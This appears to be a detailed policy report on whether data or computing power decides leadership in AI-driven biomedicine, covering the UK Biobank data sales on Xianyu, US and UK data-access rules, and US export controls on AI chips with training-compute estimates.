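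Wu and colleagues also describe how Chinese companies choose which drugs to make. Company scientists read published papers and patents from around the world, work out why a drug succeeds, and quickly try many variations. For example, Akeso's cancer drug ivonescimab blocks two proteins, PD-1 and VEGF. Drugs against each protein already existed, and Akeso found its combination by testing many designs in the laboratory. This process did not require a national pool of health records.

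China's share of drug development by disease also suggests that it is not turning a huge genetic pool into drugs. According to Wu and colleagues, China has 44% of the world's clinical-stage drug molecules for cancer and blood diseases, compared with 30% for the United States, but 22% of those for diseases of the brain and nervous system, compared with 40% for the United States. Genetic studies of brain-related traits still gain the most from larger cohorts, so a country that was using such a pool to develop drugs might be expected to do well there. This is only a hint, since brain drugs are hard to develop for many other reasons.

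*Globalizing Biotech*, an opinion column in Yicai Global, makes a case for data too. It credits large Chinese hospitals that have become research platforms, with datasets on safety and long-term outcomes, and national projects that build cohorts for particular diseases. These help companies choose the right patients for early trials. But the column describes individual hospitals and disease cohorts, which the United States and Europe also have, and the advantage is faster trials.

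Wu and colleagues expect high-quality data to matter more as AI spreads through drug development. The Chinese government seems to agree, though it has not made sharing compulsory for the data that matter most to drug companies. In May 2026 the drug regulator issued rules protecting undisclosed trial data that companies gathered themselves. According to Xinhua, this should encourage companies to build up good data. Xinhua also attributes the boom to more trials, faster reviews and an increase in approved trial sites from about 800 to more than 2,000.

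### How large, how fast and how lasting the advantage is

How much an authoritarian state gains from pooling depends on the kind of data. Compulsion adds little to existing hospital records, since few patients opt out. Compulsion could add many more genomes, but Estonia, Finland and the UAE have all enrolled large shares of their people without it. The only careful measurement of how state data affects AI companies showed a 20% increase in facial-recognition products. The effect is likely to be smaller in medicine, at least over three years, because the data is less well labeled and outcomes take longer to appear.

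Speed is the best-supported advantage of pooling data in an authoritarian state. Pudong's hospitals corrected their records far sooner than UK Biobank could get permission to use its volunteers' GP records, and the UAE went from its first samples to a million participants in seven years. But Clalit, a health fund in democratic Israel, also worked very fast because it both insured and treated its patients. An authoritarian government can impose a similar arrangement, but China's mostly has not, and the country's records remain scattered among hospitals.

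There is little evidence that the advantage lasts. The gap between the two groups of facial-recognition firms was still widening when the three-year study period ended, so it might have kept growing or closed soon afterwards. In medicine, Chinese companies have been selling foreign rights to their best new drugs at a record rate, which brings in money but gives foreign companies control of those drugs in their own markets.

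## Whether a country can keep a data lead

A country with better health data than its rivals keeps its lead only while they cannot get the useful part of that data. Foreign researchers may get permission to work on the records, and people with access may copy files and pass them on. Scientists also publish results calculated from the data, and developers release models trained on it.

### What leaves when scientists publish

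After a GWAS, researchers usually publish *summary statistics*, a file that lists each variant's estimated effect, the error of that estimate and a few other facts, such as how common the variant is. The file contains no individual's records, but it has nearly everything needed to build a polygenic score.

The one thing missing is how often neighbouring variants occur together, because a variant's published effect includes some of its neighbours' influence. Reference tables made from other people of the same ancestry supply those correlations. For two variants on a standard scale, with published effects *b₁* and *b₂* and correlation *r*, the first variant's own effect is:

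(b₁ − r × b₂) / (1 − r²)

If the published effects are 0.05 and 0.04 and the correlation is 0.8, the first variant's own effect is 0.05. Swapping the two effects in the formula gives zero for the second variant, which looked important only because it is near the first. LDpred2 and SBayesRC make this kind of correction for a million or more variants at once.

A file of summary statistics with five numbers for each of a million genetic variants takes up about 40 megabytes, small enough to email. The raw genomes of UK Biobank's participants would take up more than a billion times as much. Publishing a cohort's summary statistics gives other countries most of its value for predicting disease from genes, so a country's lead in this area lasts only until publication. FinnGen's drug-company partners get a lead of about a year before publication.

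Summary statistics have limited uses because they describe only the diseases that the original scientists chose, as those scientists defined them. Nobody can use them to find out which patients with diabetes later developed dementia, or to train a model on patients' histories.

The value of those models is in their *weights*, the parameters that training adjusts. Delphi-2M has about 2 million, which take up about 8 megabytes at four bytes each. As the Danish test showed, anyone with the weights can make forecasts for their own patients without seeing any British records. A developer who releases the weights therefore gives away most of what the model learned from the records, though not the ability to train a better one.

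A developer can also share a model's predictions without releasing the model. In September 2026 Google published the AlphaGenome Atlas, which lists the predicted effects of 9 billion single-letter changes to human DNA (three possible changes at each of about 3 billion positions). The atlas is free for academics, and *Google's map of every possible DNA typo* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies will get access through Google's cloud service. Scientists in any country can look up a patient's variant, but Google controls commercial use.

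Access to the records themselves matters most for questions nobody has asked yet. It is also the only one of these routes that the owner can close afterwards, as UK Biobank did for everyone in 2026.

### Three listings on a Chinese marketplace

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to warn that someone was selling its participants' data on Xianyu, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. According to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), published in June, the charity's staff went through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis or summary statistics that were already public, but three seemed to offer data on individual participants. UK Biobank compared the sellers' samples with its records of the data it had supplied to each project.

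| Data offered | Project it was traced to | How it got out |
|---|---|---|
| Records on all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses | Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate who was not on the project used a colleague's login |
| Protein measurements | Sample image: Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. Dataset: Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital and partners | Unexplained |
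| A table with a few health outcomes | Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee used a registered researcher's account |

The hospitals supplied the explanations in the last column, and the committee had little way to check them. UK Biobank banned every hospital named except Shanghai Ninth People's, to which it had written. Alibaba removed the listings within days, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

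A contractor working for UK Biobank obtained five datasets connected to listings on the site. Four were summary statistics that sellers were charging for, although scientists had already made them free to download from American or European websites. This suggests that this part of UK Biobank's value had already spread widely. Only the fifth dataset, from the Tongji project, contained data on individual participants.

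The stolen files contained tables rather than genomes. UK Biobank has never let researchers download whole-genome sequences, partly because they fill petabytes. This restriction matters for any data lead because sequencing raises the maximum accuracy of genetic prediction.

### Why nobody checked the files

When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, it sent them copies of the data under a contract that required their institutions to keep the copies secure and delete them after three years. A cloud platform for analysing the data opened to all researchers in September 2021, but they could still download most kinds of data until mid-2024, when UK Biobank ended nearly all downloads and locked the files it supplied through the platform.

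Researchers still had to export their results because journals require them to report those results. The platform had no check that could distinguish results from participant data. UK Biobank believes that the people behind the listings altered the participant tables, and that the platform then treated the tables as results and allowed their export.

Nine days after the warning, Collins told participants that UK Biobank would limit the size of exported files. A size limit alone would have been a weak defence, because a table with ten facts about each of 500,000 people takes up about 40 megabytes, the same as the summary statistics for a million variants. A person or program also has to check what each file contains.

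UK Biobank had known about this gap. In 2025 it agreed with the government and NHS England that GP records would not go onto the platform until the charity could check outgoing files. It estimated that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff and chose to wait for an automated system, for which it began seeking suppliers in February 2026. The platform's operator looked for unusual downloads only after they had happened, and the anonymous email, not this monitoring, exposed the sellers.

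### Seven months without a platform

At the government's request, UK Biobank shut the platform on 23 April 2026, cutting off running analyses. It told 28,582 researchers that it expected to reopen in early May. In the summer Collins moved the date to September. There would be no downloads at first, then limited manual checks later in the year and an automated system by early 2027. According to the Chinese business magazine Caixin, he announced on 22 October that an independent security company had confirmed the platform met its requirements. He said he was waiting for the government and the bodies that control NHS data to approve a staged reopening. The reopening was still only "staged" in late November, according to the University of Manchester.

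There is no good measure of how much this disrupted research. The UK Biobank committee mentioned a "serious financial impact" without giving a sum, and researchers wrote in about missed thesis deadlines and stalled paid projects. By 7 May, UK Biobank had received only 97 requests for help about the incident, against 1,182 on ordinary matters, but users then still expected to regain access within weeks. It has since extended every project by six months. It has also stopped taking applications for new projects.

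If each of those 28,582 researchers had normally spent one day a week on the data, which is an assumed but modest figure, six months of closure would amount to nearly 2,900 person-years of work. Some of that work is only postponed, and many of the researchers will have turned to other projects.

By 22 May, only 158 of the roughly 425,000 participants UK Biobank could still contact (0.04%) had confirmed that they were withdrawing. Earlier press coverage of Chinese researchers' access had led 166 to withdraw. As with England's GP records, the incident reduced the usable data mainly because officials closed the system, and withdrawals had little effect.

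### Nine recommendations and 700 missing confirmations

UK Biobank's board accepted all nine of the committee's recommendations:

1. Report any incident to a standing committee of the board within 24 hours.
2. Become able to write to every participant on the same day.
3. Commission an outside review of the security of its systems.
4. Review how researchers get access, from application to sanctions.
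5. Set up a security team that looks for misuse and for data exposed online.
6. Get researchers to delete the data they have already downloaded, and audit the results.
7. Stop participant data from leaving the platform, first with checks by hand and then with automated ones.
8. Commission research into the risk that someone could identify participants.
9. Reconsider how much risk the board is willing to accept.

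The seventh would probably have prevented the sales. The sixth covers much more data and is far harder to carry out. Between 2012 and 2024 UK Biobank sent participant data to more than 4,000 projects around the world, and about 700 institutions have yet to confirm that they deleted their copies. Confirmation doesn't prove that the data are gone, since a researcher can delete one copy and keep another. Some data have also reached public websites by accident, usually because scientists posted participants' data along with their analysis code. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that an audit comes too late for data leaked online.

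These old copies become less useful each year. UK Biobank's participants are now roughly 56 to 89 years old, so they are reaching the ages when most dementia, cancer and heart disease appears. Someone with a file from 2020 has none of the diagnoses made since and will not get the GP records either. A country that keeps following its volunteers can renew its lead even after others obtain a copy of all its earlier data, but it has to keep funding the follow-up. UK Biobank has paused new releases until 2027.

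Trained models are a newer worry. The committee saw a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' data to reproduce some of the records. A model's weights are millions of numbers with no names or rows, so a checker can't easily tell what it has memorised. Releasing the weights risks participants' privacy and gives away much of the value of their records, but if UK Biobank keeps them on its platform, hospitals will have to find another way to run models trained there.

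### What the American and British rules restrict

Governments had begun to restrict access to data before the Xianyu listings appeared. The United States now has three main restrictions, and Britain added guidance in July 2026.

| Measure | Date | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department data rule | In force 8 April 2025 | Deals that give China or five other countries access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk | Public data and federally funded research |
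| National Institutes of Health (NIH) policy | In force 4 April 2025 | Use of its controlled databases by institutions in the same six countries | Its open databases |
| BIOSECURE Act | Signed 18 December 2025 | Federal spending on equipment and services from listed biotechnology companies | Purchases that involve no federal money |
| UK genomic data guidance | Published 2 July 2026 | How government-funded holders of human genomic data grant access | Each holder still decides on applications |

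The Justice Department rule restricts data deals with China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and with companies and people they control. It applies once a deal, or a year's worth of deals with the same party, covers more than 100 Americans for genomic data, 1,000 for protein measurements and similar molecular data, or 10,000 for health records. The rule also covers de-identified data. An American company may not sell a Chinese company the records of 20,000 patients, but it may hire a Chinese supplier that handles such records if the American company follows set security measures. It may not hire a Chinese supplier to handle genomic data above the threshold. The exemptions include much of the data that drug companies must send to foreign regulators.

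A threshold of 100 people makes little sense as protection for an AI lead. Using the earlier formula for polygenic scores, a GWAS of 100 people would give an R² of about 0.0004 for a trait with h² = 0.5. The threshold makes more sense as protection against spying, since a hostile government could learn a lot about 100 officials from their genomes.

NIH, the main American funder of medical research, keeps data on individuals in databases that scientists must apply to use. The best known, dbGaP, holds people's genetic data and records of their traits and diseases. Scientists at Chinese institutions can no longer use it, but they can still download protein structures and most published summary statistics.

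The BIOSECURE Act restricts purchases rather than data. Federal agencies may not buy from a "biotechnology company of concern" or hire a contractor who would use its products for the job, and researchers may not spend federal grants on those products. Earlier drafts named BGI and other Chinese companies. The final version requires the White House budget office to publish a list by 18 December 2026, drawing partly on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which included BGI in January 2025. The law makes it less likely that Americans' samples will pass through Chinese sequencing machines and laboratories, but private companies that take no federal money may still use them.

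The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) is guidance, not law. It covers how government-funded data holders should decide on applications for access, which security requirements apply, and what to consider when an application comes from abroad. According to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026), the guidance relies on the "Five Safes", a set of principles requiring safe data, projects, people, settings and outputs. UK Biobank was already using that framework in April 2026, but it checked outputs by reviewing researchers' publications, so it did not examine unpublished files.

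### What closing costs each side

Suppose two groups of countries study people of the same ancestry for a trait with h² = 0.2. One group has a million genomes and the other has 100,000. If they combine their results, the formula gives both an accuracy (R²) of 0.157. If they stop cooperating, the larger group's R² falls only to 0.154, while the smaller group's falls by about two-thirds, to 0.050. If each group had 500,000 genomes instead, ending cooperation would lower R² by about a fifth for both.

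This is the best case for closing access to the data. In practice, the smaller group recovers nearly all of its loss if the larger one keeps publishing summary statistics, and no American or British measure prevents that. Most American and British genomes come from people of European descent, so Chinese researchers who lose access to them lose less accuracy for their own patients than the formula suggests. They would lose more in drug discovery, where ancestry matters less, and in studies that need detailed measurements, such as the protein data behind the Chinese work on dementia.

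A government could go further and stop its scientists from publishing, but this would immediately harm its own country, because other scientists could not check the results and drug companies would lose the free genetic evidence that helps them choose targets.

Security rules also restrict the country's own researchers. British, American and Japanese scientists all lost access because of three listings traced to hospitals in China. The earlier move to the cloud also raised costs, because laboratories that had used their universities' computers for free now had to rent Amazon's. Timothy Raben, a statistical geneticist at Michigan State University, told The Transmitter for *Data access changes to UK Biobank stir unease in neuroscientists* that many groups would stop this kind of research because of the cost. His own annual expenses would have doubled.

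American officials answer that openness already does their country more harm, because China takes data without giving any back. This is largely true of individuals' records. Chinese scientists ran nearly one in five of UK Biobank's approved projects in 2025, while China bars foreigners from collecting its people's genetic samples.

The charge is weaker for research results. UK Biobank requires every project, including Chinese ones, to publish its findings and return its results for other researchers to use, so a Chinese team's work on British volunteers' data adds to the British resource. Britain also invited Chinese researchers to use the data. In 2019 the heads of the Medical Research Council and of population studies at the Wellcome Trust, two of UK Biobank's main funders, attended a meeting in Beijing to encourage this. The United States has also restricted its own data since April 2025,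 and its largest pool of patient records, Cosmos, was never open to outsiders from any country.

Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that the problem in April was data moving on to places that nobody had approved, not international collaboration or data sharing itself. On that view, the remedy is to supervise researchers for as long as they have access, instead of relying on a check at the start. Sending researchers' programs to the data, as OpenSAFELY does, goes further because nobody outside has records to sell. A country that did this would protect its volunteers better but wouldn't keep much of a lead in genetic prediction, because foreign scientists would still leave with summary statistics.

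A data lead looks easiest to keep in models trained on patients' histories, because the owner can hold on to both the records and the weights. Epic does this with Cosmos, and no rival has publicly disclosed anything as large. But Epic's researchers have published how they turned records into tokens and how large a model to train for a given amount of data. A health system in China or Europe that managed to link enough records could use the same method.

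## What this means for strategies built on computing power

A Chinese health system that copied Epic's method would need chips as well as linked records. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, on the theory that a country with less computing power will train fewer and weaker models. How much the restrictions matter in medicine depends on how much computing power each kind of medical model needs.

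### How a limit on chips is supposed to work

Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so governments can restrict who buys them. A developer left with a tenth of the chips can spend ten times as long on the same training run, or finish on time with a tenth of the compute and accept a weaker model. Under Waxler and colleagues' scaling law for patient records, the weaker model would be about a third of the size and would train on about a third as many tokens.

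The delay matters little if the original run took a week, but it is crippling if the run took most of a year. A limit on chips therefore affects the largest models most. It also restricts how much a model can be used after training, because every use requires chips.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest rule, describes the rule's aim as limiting Chinese companies' ability to develop and deploy the most advanced AI for military and civilian purposes. Medicine is only one of those purposes, so the controls could have little effect there and still achieve what Washington mainly wants.

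### The rules in December 2026

In December 2025 President Trump loosened the export controls he had inherited. He said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. Since January 2026 officials have considered applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Nvidia still cannot sell its newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips to China.

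The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licence records on 19 November 2026 through *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China and that the Commerce Department approved 879,868 between December 2025 and May 2026. Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's was 75,000.

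Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China at first, despite US approvals. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US commerce official, described the exports as a "very small quantity" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing was partly responsible. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China was admitting H200s case by case, that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, and that Chinese-made chips had come to dominate the market. In November, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from H200 and related sales in China, and said it had since stopped shipping H200s there.

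Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. American officials decided in 2009 that selling computing time over a network was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Commerce Department's export office, BIS, narrowed that exemption with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule should stop companies from getting around the controls through data centres in third countries.

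A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 peaks at about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000, and the threshold equals about 750 H200s. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

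The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. It may change again, because BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and Trump and Xi Jinping did not resolve their dispute over AI chips when they met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

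### How large the gap is

Nobody has published a full count of the AI chips in either country. In March 2025, Epoch AI estimated that about 75% of the computing power of known AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15% was in China. Its list covered at most a fifth of the world's total, and both countries have built a great deal since.

SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, more recently estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). That is about a million chips if each draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. The data centres that OpenAI and Nvidia planned in 2025 would draw 10 gigawatts, nearly seven times as much, for one American company.

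Some chips clearly get past the controls. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to Congress that some of the company's chips had ended up in China but said Nvidia had not known. China is therefore well behind in total computing power but still has a substantial amount, and a million chips would be plenty for most of biomedicine.

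### Where the limit binds

Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If the chip that peaks at 10¹⁵ operations a second averages 40% of that speed, it completes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. Dividing a model's training compute by this number gives the *chip-days* needed to train it. The table also gives the cost of renting the chips at an assumed $3 an hour.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Chip-days | On 64 chips | On 750 chips | Rent |
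|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygenic score from 500,000 people | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.006 | Seconds | Seconds | Under $1 |
| Epic's largest patient-record model | 1.4 × 10²² | 405 | 6 days | 13 hours | $29,000 |
| Largest ESMC protein model | 2.4 × 10²³ | 6,900 | 109 days | 9 days | $500,000 |
| Largest Evo 2 genome model | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 64,000 | 2.7 years | 85 days | $4.6 million |
| Large general-purpose model | 10²⁶ | 2.9 million | 124 years | 11 years | $208 million |

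The figure for polygenic scores is a generous estimate. Testing 10 million variants in 500,000 people, at about four operations per person for each variant, takes about 2 × 10¹³ operations, which the chip would finish in a twentieth of a second. Real programs must also account for relatives and differences in ancestry, so the table assumes 10,000 times as much work. Even then, reading the genomes from storage would take longer than the arithmetic. The figure for Evo 2 comes from applying the six-times rule to its largest version, which has 40 billion parameters.

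These figures cover one successful run, but teams train many trial models first. If the trials took ten times as much compute as the final run, Epic's project would need about two months on 64 chips and $290,000 in rent, which a university could pay. Evo 2 would need more than two years on 750 chips. Large genome models are therefore the first biomedical models that the new limit on renting chips abroad would seriously hinder.

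General-purpose models need far more computing power. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 289 days on 10,000 chips, which China's biggest companies can manage. The 150,000 chips approved for Tencent would finish it in 19 days if they all arrived and were used for nothing else. But 10²⁶ is a round figure for a large model, and the newest American models probably took more, though their developers don't publish the numbers. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 289 days on 100,000 chips. At that scale, the controls can determine how many Chinese companies are able to compete.

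### Chips for simulating patients and running agents

The table leaves out the compute a model uses after training. The rule of thumb for training language-type models is six operations per parameter and token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. A finished model only makes predictions, so it needs about two.

Epic's largest model, with 1 billion parameters, therefore needs about 2 billion operations to generate each token. A forecast from 60 simulated futures of up to 2,000 tokens each takes at most 2.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, which the assumed chip can do in less than a second. In one test, Waxler and colleagues simulated 25 possible years for each of 20,000 patients. If every simulation had run to 2,000 tokens, the test would have taken about 83 minutes on one such chip.

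Making one such forecast for each of China's roughly 300 million hospital admissions a year would take about six chips running continuously. Making a new forecast every month for all 1.4 billion people would take about 320. Both numbers might be ten times as high, because models usually use chips less efficiently when generating text than when training. Even 3,200 chips is a tiny fraction of what China has, and Chinese-made chips could do the work.

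AI agents that carry out research use much more compute. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent processes 10 million tokens per task and its model performs 10¹² operations per token. Each task then takes about 0.29 chip-days, so an institute running 10,000 tasks a day would keep 2,900 chips busy. That is nearly four times as many as a foreign data centre may provide to Chinese companies without crossing the threshold. Over a year, the agents would use more than a third as much compute as the 10²⁶ training run.

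SemiAnalysis thinks that Chinese AI companies may respond to the November rule by training at home and running their models abroad. If so, their agents would depend on foreign data centres, which American officials can regulate more easily than chips already in China.

### Do chip controls miss biomedicine?

Polygenic scores, patient-record models and most protein models don't need enough chips for the controls to matter. A Chinese hospital with good linked records could train a model as large as Epic's on a few dozen chips. More compute might not help these models much anyway. Epic's largest model had already made a dozen passes through its training records, and ESM2 predicted the effects of mutations best at 650 million parameters, even though its largest version has 15 billion.

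Supporters of controls can reply that specialised models are becoming less important. OpenAI's November 2026 model scored 26 points higher on the company's own MedChemBench than its leading model of August. A rival three months behind would have been choosing compounds with a much weaker assistant. Researchers also use general-purpose models to write code, read papers and analyse data in every other part of biomedicine, so a shortage of chips could slow all of it.

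The strength of this reply depends on how far behind the controls keep Chinese developers. In March 2026, more than three years after the first controls, Stanford HAI put the best American general-purpose model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips abroad then, so that figure doesn't show how well the present rules work. The gap may widen if the November rule works.

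Even a wider gap would matter little for medicines unless it lasted. A country whose models trail by six months would get each improvement six months late, a small part of the eight years that the chief executive of Novartis expects drug development to take even with AI. The lag would become decisive if AI soon builds its own successors, as Amodei expects, because each generation would then widen the gap. Advocates of chip controls in biomedicine are therefore relying mainly on that prediction and much less on anything specific to medicine.

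### What Chinese laboratories are short of

Chinese biomedical researchers have trained very large models under the controls. Between January and June 2023, the company BioMap and Tsinghua University trained xTrimoPGLM, a protein model with 100 billion parameters, on about a trillion tokens. By the six-times rule, the training took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, two and a half times as much as the largest ESMC model. They used 768 Nvidia A100 chips, which are each about a third as fast as the assumed chip and which the United States had stopped selling to China a few months earlier.

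The Pudong laboratory's main problems have been with its records and security rules, and Shanghai Aijin looked abroad partly for more diverse patients. The value of Chinese drug companies' foreign licensing deals more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, when the controls were already in force.

The chip licences are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Inquisitr names four approved buyers, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, and none is mainly a biomedical company. But these four account for about 31% of the approved chips, so drug companies may be among the other buyers. Drug companies may also rent computing power from the technology companies.

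This evidence is skewed towards laboratories that succeeded. A team that gave up on a model for lack of chips would have no paper to publish, and a company might not want its investors to know. The BioMap example also predates research agents, and BioMap could still use A100s bought before the ban. Judging by public evidence, chips were not the main obstacle for Chinese biomedical laboratories up to 2026, but that could change if agents take over much of the work.

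### Other levers and what they cost

A government that wants to lead in AI biomedicine has options besides building up computing power, and most of them are based on a different view of what decides which country leads.

| Lever | View it follows from | Known costs |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Computing power decides | $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule, by SemiAnalysis's count |
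| Linking records | Data decides | £600 million to launch Britain's HDRS; £7.2 million for its first 11 linkage projects |
| Laboratory datasets | Data decides, and neither decides | $500 million for Biohub's Virtual Biology Initiative |
| Secure data environments | Data decides | Over 80 full-time staff for UK Biobank to check exported files by hand |
| Alliances that pool data | Data decides, though no single country needs to own them | Mostly legal and technical work |
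| Faster trials | Neither decides | Mostly regulators' staff and hospital capacity |

Chip controls require little public spending, but American companies lose sales and the government loses its 25% share of them, about $600 million on a quarter like the one Nvidia reported in November. Governments, charities or companies have to pay directly for the other measures, which work whether or not a rival has chips.

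Linking existing records is cheap. The 11 British projects cost about £650,000 each. By the earlier estimate, GP records could increase the accuracy of UK Biobank's polygenic score for a disease that affects 1% of people by more than 50%, which no amount of extra computing power would do. Getting permission is harder and took more than a decade in Britain.

New laboratory data cost much more. Holko and colleagues want the US government to commission large datasets designed for AI, because models such as AlphaFold learned from data that scientists had collected for other purposes. They estimate that their whole programme, which includes standards and a secure portal, would cost tens of billions of dollars over a decade, and compare this with the roughly $27 billion the United States requested for biodefence-related spending in 2026 alone. They answer the objection that companies can build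 such datasets better by arguing that companies pay for data they can own and sell soon, which leaves out long studies and data for public use.

The shortage exists in at least one field, since the standard datasets for predicting how cells respond cover only 1,000 to 1,500 altered genes. But if the government publishes the data, as it does with protein structures, Chinese laboratories will train on it too. This approach fits the third view as well as the first, because the money pays mainly for experiments and skilled staff.

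Giving each of England's 11 regional secure data environments eight AI chips would cost about $2.6 million at an assumed $30,000 a chip, before servers and staff. Staff are the continuing expense. The 80 people UK Biobank would need to check exported files would cost £4.8 million a year at an assumed £60,000 each. Holko and colleagues warn that secure data environments could become new bottlenecks without steady funding.

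In genetics, alliances offer the most for the least money. Suppose three countries each have a cohort of half a million people of similar ancestry. For a disease that affects 1% of people, one cohort gives an R² of about 0.12, and the three combined give 0.24. The countries need to exchange only summary results. American restrictions on data sharing name six countries, none of them close allies, so they don't prevent this exchange. Europe and North America together can also find as many patients with most diseases as one very large country can study, so an alliance can match the advantage China gets from its population.

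Faster trials depend least on data or chips. China's shorter wait for permission to start human trials takes nearly 14 months off the development of each drug, which is longer than any lead in general-purpose models that export controls have produced so far. However, Barwick and colleagues attribute far more of the growth in Chinese trials to insurance reform than to faster approval. A country that copied the insurance reform would have to spend more on medicines, and foreign companies selling there would also benefit.
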